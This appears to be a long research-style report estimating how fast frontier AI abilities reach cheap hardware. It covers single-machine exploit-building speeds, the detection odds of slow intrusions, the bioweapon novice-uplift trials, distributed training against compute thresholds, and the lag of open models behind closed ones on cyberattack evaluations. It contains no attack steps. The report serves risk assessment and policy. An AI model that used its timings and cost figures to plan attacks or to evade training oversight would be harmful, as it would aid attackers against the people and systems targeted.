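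GLM 5.3 was tested on six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each version, it had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer, using only information that was public on the release date. It succeeded against all six for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week.

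By a rough estimate, the server might sometimes have finished before the next weekly update, but the desktop would have been more than a month late. Peng and colleagues list a speed of 215 tokens a second for GLM-5.2 on commercial services. If GLM 5.3 ran equally fast for Ament and colleagues, the desktop, at 2.64 tokens a second, would be about 80 times slower and would have needed 40 days for the fastest attempt, instead of 12 hours. The server, at 28 tokens a second, would have needed almost four days for the same attempt and about 15 for one that used the full 48 hours. These estimates exaggerate the delay by treating all 12 hours as writing time, but they also assume one agent at a time. If the researchers ran several at once, a single machine would be slower still.

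Shipping updates faster therefore hinders slow machines more than fast ones. When the gap was 19 days, even the server's 15-day run would have finished in time.

The $1,000 price also excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. Trial and error on that scale would take a single machine years. They spent about as much on Chrome without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Later attempts should therefore be harder.

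Forty days is still fast enough for some targets. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 published flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. A desktop that needs 40 days would be about as fast as the skilled people behind such attacks were then, and its user would not need their skill. The machines most at risk are those whose owners rarely update them, such as medical devices and industrial control systems. A slow attacker would usually reach popular targets after other attackers had. According to Digital Today's summary, Google's M-Trends 2026 report describes two flaws that attackers used soon after disclosure, one within 20 hours and the other within 10.

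A better model would shorten the delay more than a faster machine would. Xiao and colleagues allowed Mythos Preview only 3 million tokens per attempt. By the timetable above, the laptop would need about nine hours for that many tokens, if it could run a model that good at the same speed.

### Live intrusion

During an intrusion, every extra hour gives the defenders another chance to notice. Suppose that a security team has a 10% chance of catching an intruder during a five-hour attack, and that the risk per hour stays the same. If an attack takes n times as long, the chance of staying unnoticed is

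0.9ⁿ

The chance of going undetected is 90% for the five-hour attack, 35% for one that takes ten times as long, and about 0.003% for one that takes a hundred times as long. These figures assume a 10% chance of detection every five hours. That number is invented, and AISI's ranges can't be used to measure the real one because no security team watches them. The risk may also depend more on how many suspicious actions the intruder takes than on how many hours pass, in which case slowness would matter less. But a slow attacker is also more likely to lose access, since connections close, people change passwords and administrators install updates.

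The server might be fast enough for some intrusions, since by the timetable above it would get through 100 million tokens in 4.5 to 10 hours. The laptop would be too slow, taking 12 days, or almost half an hour per step. AISI's successful runs cost at most a few hundred dollars, so an attacker who can rent hardware has little reason to accept such a delay.

### Biological weapons

If models can give a novice dangerous help with biological weapons, even the laptop is probably fast enough to provide it. At half a token a second, it would produce 2.4 million tokens in eight weeks, or nearly 5,000 pages of advice. Each long answer would take half an hour or more, which is awkward in the middle of an experiment but short compared with the time cells take to grow.

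How much models help is less clear, because results on computers and in laboratories differ sharply. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used several benchmarks, novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some tests they did better than experts. But they did worse than the models alone, which suggests that people often fail to make full use of the help.

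The largest laboratory trial found much less benefit. From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were as close to equal in size as possible, those percentages represent four people and five people.

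With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the group with models did better on 16 of 17 smaller steps, although the overall advantage was not statistically significant. So the trial is good evidence against a very large benefit for novices in 2025, but not against a modest one.

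The trial's participants also used models from mid-2025, and today's models, including the open ones, are much more capable. A trained biologist could gain more than a novice, because they can ask better questions, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the work, but neither study measured this.

Giving the model more time to think probably wouldn't have helped the novices much. They had to learn to handle samples and equipment, and no program could immediately check whether a step had worked. A run of 100 million tokens can produce a longer plan, but someone still has to test it by doing slow laboratory experiments one at a time.

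### Research that needs thousands of agents

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations shows the scale at which a single machine stops being useful. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that these equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked together and reached the proof 88 hours after the first one started. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly 100 years of work for one agent, though this estimate is somewhat too high because some agents joined later.

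The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, each averaging 41 a second. The desktop would need more than 450 years to write as much, and the server about 150, or 90 if it ran several agents at once. OpenAI executives put the cost of the proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the agents' 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million.

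Much of this work went into approaches that failed. Someone who knew which approach would work could have used far fewer tokens, but nobody knew beforehand. OpenAI's agents explored many approaches in parallel, and the company passed the most useful findings from one group to another. A single machine would have to try the approaches one after another. If hardware costs fell tenfold every two years, as the first section assumed, the owner of the desktop would finish sooner by waiting five and a half years to start, and the work would then take less than a year.

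Some hard problems need fewer agents. During the same effort, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours to prove a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, or seven months for one agent. If those agents wrote at the same average speed, the server could produce as many tokens in ten months. A patient group could therefore generate enough tokens for the Euler result, though not for the other one. It would still need OpenAI's internal model, which nobody outside the company can download.

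AI research is harder to do slowly than mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without any experiments. Converting the Navier–Stokes proof into a form a program could check, and then checking it, took another 17 hours. To find out whether a new training method works on large models, researchers usually have to train one with it, and a frontier training run would take centuries on a single chip, as the first section showed. A small group could still work on problems it can test on its own machines. For example, Li wrote a program for running a 748-billion-weight model and tested it on one laptop. Research of this kind makes cheap machines more useful to everyone who has one.

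## Can many home computers do the work of a data centre?

Home computers linked over the internet can together run a model that is too large for any one of them, but they generate only a few tokens a second for each answer. They can also train models, though on a much smaller scale than a data centre. The best-documented training run that relied largely on consumer cards used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 0.3% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

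### Running one model on many machines

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers in a fixed order. The simplest way to split this work across machines is pipeline parallelism, in which each machine runs a few consecutive layers and sends the result to the machine that holds the next ones. The result for one token is only about 10 kilobytes if the model represents each token with 5,120 numbers of 16 bits each.

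Tensor parallelism instead divides the arithmetic inside every layer, so all the machines work on the same token at once but have to exchange results in every layer. Putting different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different machines also requires these exchanges, and each layer has to wait for the slowest machine. *Beyond Uniform Experts* (Zang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that when DeepSeek-R1 ran on eight linked chips, the busiest chip often had to fetch 6 to 10 more experts than the least busy one. These methods need the fast links of a data centre, so pipelines are more realistic for home connections.

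In a pipeline, every token has to visit every machine, and the next token can't start until the last one is finished:

time per token ≈ time to run all the layers + number of hops × delay per hop

Adding machines doesn't shorten the first term, because only one machine at a time works on a given token. If ten homes share a model and each hop takes 30 milliseconds, the network alone takes 0.3 seconds per token. The group therefore can't write more than 3.3 tokens a second, however fast its graphics cards are.

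Measured speeds are in this range. BigScience lists speeds for *Petals*, its early network in which volunteers each serve part of a model, of up to 6 tokens a second with Llama 2 (70 billion weights) and up to 4 with Falcon (180 billion). *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites about one step a second for Petals with BLOOM (176 billion).

Machines in the same building do better, but splitting a model between them still slows it down. In *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026), two PCs on the same WiFi network generated 16.3 tokens a second, while one PC running the whole model generated 24.5. Splitting the model added 20 milliseconds per token, about 6 from the network and 14 from the software. Handling two requests at once and using speculative decoding, which checked four tokens per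 trip, raised the total to 44 tokens a second, or about 22 per request. That is slightly slower than the single PC without either technique.

Splitting a model that fits on one machine isn't worthwhile, even over a fast cable. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports that running a model as a pipeline across two linked Nvidia desktop computers did not significantly outperform running a separate copy on each. McKelvey (2026), in *Mesh LLM*, describes a program that chooses automatically whether to run a model on the user's own machine, send the request to another, or split the model across several.

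Splitting a model across machines helps more when a single machine would have to read the weights from disk. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would fit on thirty desktops with 64 gigabytes of memory each, at 52 gigabytes per machine. Generating each token requires reading about 58 gigabytes of active weights. If every desktop reads its share from memory at 50 gigabytes a second and each hop takes 30 milliseconds, a token takes about two seconds. By the previous estimate, one desktop reading the same weights from its disk would need 8.5 seconds. Thirty machines would write a single answer only about four times as fast as one.

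The group of computers would do better working on many answers at once, because each machine could work on a different request while the others are busy. With about fifty requests in progress, and enough memory for all of them, the group would write about 26 tokens a second in total. Thirty desktops working separately, each running the model from its own disk, would write a total of 3.5 tokens a second. These are estimates, and real software would add delays, as it did on the Intel PCs.

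Long inputs are a further problem. At 10 kilobytes per token, a text of 92,000 tokens produces almost a gigabyte of results at every hop, which takes about two minutes to send at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed. Sending the results in pieces lets the delays overlap, but the first word of the output still comes late.

Independent attempts, such as searches of different programs for flaws, need no such network.

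### Why training needs fast links

Ordinary training requires far more communication than running a model. Each machine or group of machines holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. It then computes a gradient, which gives the change to make to each weight. The machines average their gradients, apply the same update and start the next step together. A gradient contains one number per weight, so at every step the machines exchange about as many numbers as the model has weights.

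Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the communication time for training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights and about 235,000 updates. At 60 megabits a second, sending and receiving the data for one update would take about eight days. The whole run would take about 5,000 years, not counting computation.

Working in step also makes training fragile, since one broken machine stops all the others. Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). A company can replace a chip and resume from a saved copy, but a network of volunteers, where machines may leave every few minutes, would spend most of its time restarting.

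### Communicating less often

DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets each machine take many steps before it synchronises with the others. Its developers found only a small loss of quality with up to 500 steps between exchanges. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, that would cut 5,000 years of communication to ten. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 32 would cut it further, to about 15 months. Later methods also send only the largest changes, save the others for a later round, and exchange some of the weights while the machines continue to train.

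The copies diverge between exchanges, so these savings make training less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of participants. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continues to 10,000 participants, a scale nobody has tested, they would need about six times as many FLOP as a data centre to train an equally good model.

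DiLoCo also doesn't solve the memory problem, because each participant needs room for a whole copy of the model. To train a large model this way, every participant needs something close to a small data centre.

### Runs on scattered data-centre chips

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from single runs that a large company spreads over several of its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of the second kind, using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. This approach could help a company that can't get enough electricity at one site, but not someone who lacks chips.

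Most of the large community runs have also used data-centre chips. The table compares them with Pluralis-8B, which used many consumer cards. Training compute for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B is estimated at the usual six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s | Training 82% of the time |
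| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Machines of approved participants | – |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | About 20 participants with eight B200s each | Training 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s at five sites | 31% of peak speed while training |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus the company's own | 24% of peak speed |

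The efficiency figures measure different things. A chip can be training 94.5% of the time and still reach only a third of its peak arithmetic speed.

Covenant-72B used the most compute of these runs. Each participant trained alone for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). From every 4,096 numbers in those changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This required 146 times less data than sending every number at 32 bits.

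The stated communication time looks too short for an ordinary connection. At this compression, each participant has to upload about 2 gigabytes per round and download nearly 40 gigabytes from the other 19. At the stated limit of 500 megabits a second per node, the download alone would take ten minutes, and the chips would be training only two-thirds of the time. The stated time would roughly fit if the limit applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips.

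Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on almost twice as many tokens in a data centre. So training over the internet can produce a competent model. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026. Using more compute doesn't guarantee a competent model either. In the comparison by Lidin and colleagues, Consilience used several times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four options.

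Covenant-72B was open to anyone with eight B200s, which cost about $50 an hour to rent. Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that almost nobody can join on those terms. Orion-100B divided the model into 16 parts, so that each participant needed only one A100 at $1.25 an hour. The run demonstrated the method, training at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place, but it stopped after two days to save money and didn't produce a useful model. At its rate of 9,000 tokens a second, training on a trillion tokens would take three and a half years, not counting the pauses to synchronise.

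### A run on consumer cards

Pluralis Research ran the main test on consumer cards from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Avraham and colleagues split an 8.6-billion-weight model into seven parts, and each machine held one part. Several machines held the same part, so the run could continue when one of them left. Over the 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times.

The machines had to pass on results for 4,096 tokens at a time, or 671 megabits. At 200 megabits a second, the minimum connection allowed, sending them in full would take more than three seconds. The model's design restricts these results so that the machines can send a hundredth as many numbers and reconstruct the rest exactly. Copies of the same part of the model also averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, in the background.

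The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. Its training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed close to that of a centralised comparison run. However, both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures the effect of scattering the machines but not any loss of quality from compression.

Many of these machines probably weren't in homes. Half had at least 504 gigabytes of main memory, while at most 11% of the computers with an RTX 5090 in the Tideway study had more than 128 gigabytes. More likely, many contributors used servers fitted with consumer cards. Of the outside machines, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, and another 22% had the L40S, a data-centre card. Pluralis also ran the first and last parts of the model entirely on its own machines, which had 30% of the network's arithmetic capacity, and added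 four machines to each of the other five parts.

The Pluralis run was small compared with a current data-centre run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the plan was to use 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months on eleven racks of 72 chips each. At that pace, the racks would do as much computation in a day as the Pluralis network did in 40 days.

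Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, because most of the work can consist of running the model to produce attempts, which machines can do separately. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing 32-billion-weight model this way. According to Epoch AI, the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. A group that starts from an open-weight model could therefore divide much of its further training among ordinary machines, as long as each could run the model.

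### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible. Larger models make it easier in one respect, because the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that machines in a pipeline must send but quadruples the arithmetic they must do.

Finding enough chips is the harder problem. In December 2025, the largest active network Epoch AI found was computing at 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second, about 1/300 the rate of a frontier data centre. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the networks can keep growing that fast.

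Epoch AI used two older projects to estimate the limits of distributed training. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network of that size could complete 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days if it could use all of that speed for training. The Bitcoin network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy a data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

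The upper figure depends on paying people, as Bitcoin does, whereas Folding@home relied on donated computing. Pluralis admitted only about 60 outside machines at a time and so had more offers than it could use, but only 612 different internet addresses ever asked to join. Even so, a network as large as Folding@home could already pass 10²⁵ FLOP, though many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training over the internet will stay far behind.

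### 10²⁵ FLOP in card-years

The fastest card Pluralis allowed in its run was Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with a peak of 504 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training. At that run's 24.2% efficiency, the card performs 1.2 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or 3.8 × 10²¹ in a year. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 2,600 card-years.

An estimate based on the run itself is somewhat higher, because most of the contributors' cards were slower. Roughly 100 machines, including the company's own, produced 3.08 × 10²² FLOP in 40 days. At that rate, they would need 36 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3,600 machine-years.

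A network of 2,600 of the faster cards could finish in a year, if it stayed as efficient with 26 times as many machines. At 600 watts per card and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $2.7 million. A small group with ten cards would take 260 years.

### Why nobody should train for decades

The group would finish sooner by starting later, as in the first section's example of a ten-year job. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline T, who buys hardware at time S and trains until the deadline. If the performance that a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year, the total computation is proportional to

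e^(gS) × (T − S)

The total is largest when the run length, T − S, equals 1/g, so a longer run isn't worth doing. The earlier example assumed faster improvement, so its limit was only about ten months.

If hardware improves by 28% a year, the limit is about 3.6 years. Better training methods shorten it, because a run that starts later can get more from each operation. Epoch AI has since updated the rates to 35% a year for hardware and threefold a year for methods, which gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a plausible range of 6 to 14 months.

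At these rates, the group with the 260-year job would finish soonest by saving its money for about 4.2 years and then buying new cards. The training would take 8.6 months, so the group would have an equally good model in less than five years. This assumes that the group can learn the better methods. If only hardware improved, the group would finish soonest by waiting about 14 and a half years, and it would be done after 18 years.

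A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* objected that developers can save a partly trained model and continue with better hardware and methods. Sevilla and colleagues reply that a developer with a fixed budget still gets the most from spending it all at the best moment. A growing budget makes upgrades useful, but better methods still favour a late start if the developer has to choose the method at the beginning. In a case they added in May 2026, with growing budgets, upgrades and better methods, the limit is 10.2 months.

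Real developers don't follow the model exactly. In *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a defender of the argument accepts that companies mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of releasing late, but still expects a limit of about a year to roughly hold.

A group that already owns its ten cards might as well use them while it waits, but they would complete only 1.6% of the job in 4.2 years. Downloading an existing model would be much quicker. Epoch AI lists Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download, among the models trained at about this scale.

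## How soon do frontier abilities reach cheap hardware by waiting alone?

When a closed frontier model reaches a new level of capability, someone who simply waits can expect an open-weight model to match it in about four to eight months. A model that fits on a single gaming card takes longer, up to about a year. The shorter lag doesn't apply to home computers because the best open models are far too large for them. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, while the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory.

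### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2026, several groups measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, from mathematics to cyberattack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyberattack, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index.

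| Measured by | Published | Open models | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The best one available each day from January to May | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The four-month and eight-month figures differ partly because they count the lag differently. Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models in Epoch AI's data, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. The lag is therefore more than eight months if counted from GPT-5, whose level K2.6 had reached, but only five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, which still scored higher.

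CAISI measures the lag from the release of GPT-5, the model that V4 Pro roughly matched. Epoch AI measures it from the last day when the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one. This rule favors open models because it counts a slightly lower score as a match. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its own list of benchmarks, including some that aren't public, before it saw any results.

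| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Security challenges (from a public platform) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro nearly matches the closed models on science and mathematics, where all three are close to full marks and the tests can't show much of a gap. It falls well behind on the other tests. To combine the results, CAISI assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

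1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

and found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the scores. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which makes its odds of solving a task more than 12 times as good. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

AISI's results for the same model show that the lag is longer on longer tasks. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best cyber model even at release. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the narrow tasks and almost seven on the network attack. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

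It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure fell from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly from the three months it reported in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Six months, give or take a couple, is a reasonable working figure for demanding tasks.

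### What Kimi K3 could and couldn't do

The lag varies widely between abilities, which an average hides. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, then the newest large open model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached 28.5.

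By this measure, K3 was three to five months behind. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in February, and Claude Mythos Preview had averaged 22 in April. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten attempts. If K3's true success rate is 10%, a user has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. That rate is very uncertain, however, because it is based on a single success in ten attempts.

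Repetition would have helped much less with building exploits. The institutes tested K3 on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 made partial progress and scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

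That gap soon narrowed. By September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues had found that GLM-5.3, another open model, could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this. AISI had warned in July that its measured lag couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. GLM-5.3 largely repeated it, at least for exploits. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but short of the best closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

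### The price of a run

Open models are also cheaper to rent than the closed models they catch up with. According to AISI, a run of 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges costs about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GLM-5.2 figure is about twice the $21 estimated earlier from records of everyday programming, probably because the cyber runs used a different mix of stored, new and written tokens.

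V4 Pro's run was the cheapest, but it got less far through the network than the others. A fairer comparison takes the models in pairs and uses only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On these, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. For tasks that V4 Pro could reliably solve, five months of waiting cut the price by a factor of about 45.

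Companies with closed models also learn to provide last year's abilities for much less, so openness isn't the only reason for such savings. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

### What fits on one gaming card

People who rent hardware can use large open models immediately, but someone who wants a fast model on their own gaming card has to wait for a small model with similar abilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. One such card, the RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500 at the time.

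The lag was 7.4 months on graduate-level science questions, 7.3 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 6.3 on a combined index that includes both tests. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning because LM Arena has no fixed list of questions to train on, though developers can still train a model to write answers that voters like.

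The study also assumed short texts. A card has to hold the model's weights, its stored results for the text so far, and about 2 GiB of other data. Epoch AI allowed 0.54 bytes per weight and 6.6 GiB for the stored results from 8,000 tokens of text. An RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB of memory, which leaves room for a model with about 40 billion weights. With 20,000 tokens, the stored results grow to about 15 GiB, and the card can fit only about 25 billion weights. The programming agent in Kim's study worked with a median of 92,000 tokens, which would need about 75 GiB at the same rate, more than twice the card's memory. Newer models store these results more compactly, but a lag measured on short questions probably understates the lag for long tasks such as cyberattacks.

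Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, came out in February 2026, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 144.9. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0 in February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3 in April 2025), so it was 10 to 12 months behind. The same method gave a lag of five to eight months for Kimi K2.6, so fitting on one card seems to add about four or five months to the wait. This estimate is rough because it rests on one small model whose score has a wide margin of error, from 141 to 151.

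Memory prices have risen, so for now frontier abilities reach home computers mainly because models of a given ability get smaller, not because larger machines get cheaper.

### Why abilities become cheap so quickly

Better training methods and model designs account for much of the fall in cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used benchmark results and archived prices from April 2024 onwards to estimate how the price of reaching a given score changed. They counted the cost of running the whole benchmark instead of the price per token, because newer models often write many more tokens. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

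Some of that fall comes from companies accepting smaller profits as they compete, and some from cheaper chips. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. They then adjusted for falling hardware prices. That left about a threefold improvement a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. For someone who keeps the same machine, this part matters most because it needs no new hardware. If it continued, a task that takes 12 days on a laptop today would take about four days on the same laptop a year from now.

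Abilities near the frontier get cheaper fastest. On graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The newest abilities, which include the dangerous ones, may therefore become much cheaper soon after they appear. But the evidence is thin for software engineering, the field closest to cyberattack. Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 prices for it, too few to rule out the possibility that the price did not fall at all.

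Distillation, or training a small model on a stronger one's outputs, also helps small models catch up. The stronger model has already written out its reasoning, so the small one can learn it with much less computation than discovering it by trial and error would take.

In Epoch AI's data, for example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B model from September 2024 scored 47% on the science questions. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a version trained on the output of its much larger R1 model. This version scored 62%, though it was the same size and ran on the same card. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning, so each answer also took longer to write.

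Companies might slow the spread of an ability by restricting access to the first model that has it, since a student model needs a teacher, but the evidence from 2026 isn't encouraging. Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 reached a similar level at building exploits about five months later. Other closed models had improved in the meantime, and developers can also make progress without a teacher. Epoch AI notes that open developers have increased their training compute about as fast as closed ones.

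### Why the lag may be longer than it looks

Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open models of every size, as CAISI's results for V4 Pro suggest. The measurements also leave out models that companies have built but not released, such as the internal model OpenAI used for its Navier–Stokes proof. Open models are therefore further behind the best existing models than any figure in the table shows. Unreleased models matter less for estimating when a particular ability will become available to anyone, because that lag is measured from when a known model first shows the ability.

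The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study in which the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete doubled every 5.7 months. Open models trailed by 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks half as long. When the best models can complete three-hour tasks, the gap is an hour and a half. Three doublings later, they can complete 24-hour tasks and the gap is 12 hours.

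Progress at the frontier has since sped up. On Epoch AI's index, the top score rose about 9 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. It then rose about 15 points in six and a half months, reaching 174 with Claude Fable 5.2, a score Epoch AI reported in November 2026. A six-month lag amounted to between six and seven points at the earlier pace and about 13 at the later one, assuming scores from the two dates are comparable.

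A wider gap helps defenders who have access to the stronger models, but it doesn't reduce what an attacker can do with an open model. AISI reports that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April 2026 and that two closed models can now take over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, was already at the top of Epoch AI's index in October. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open model should be able to take over Zero Energy by about May 2027.

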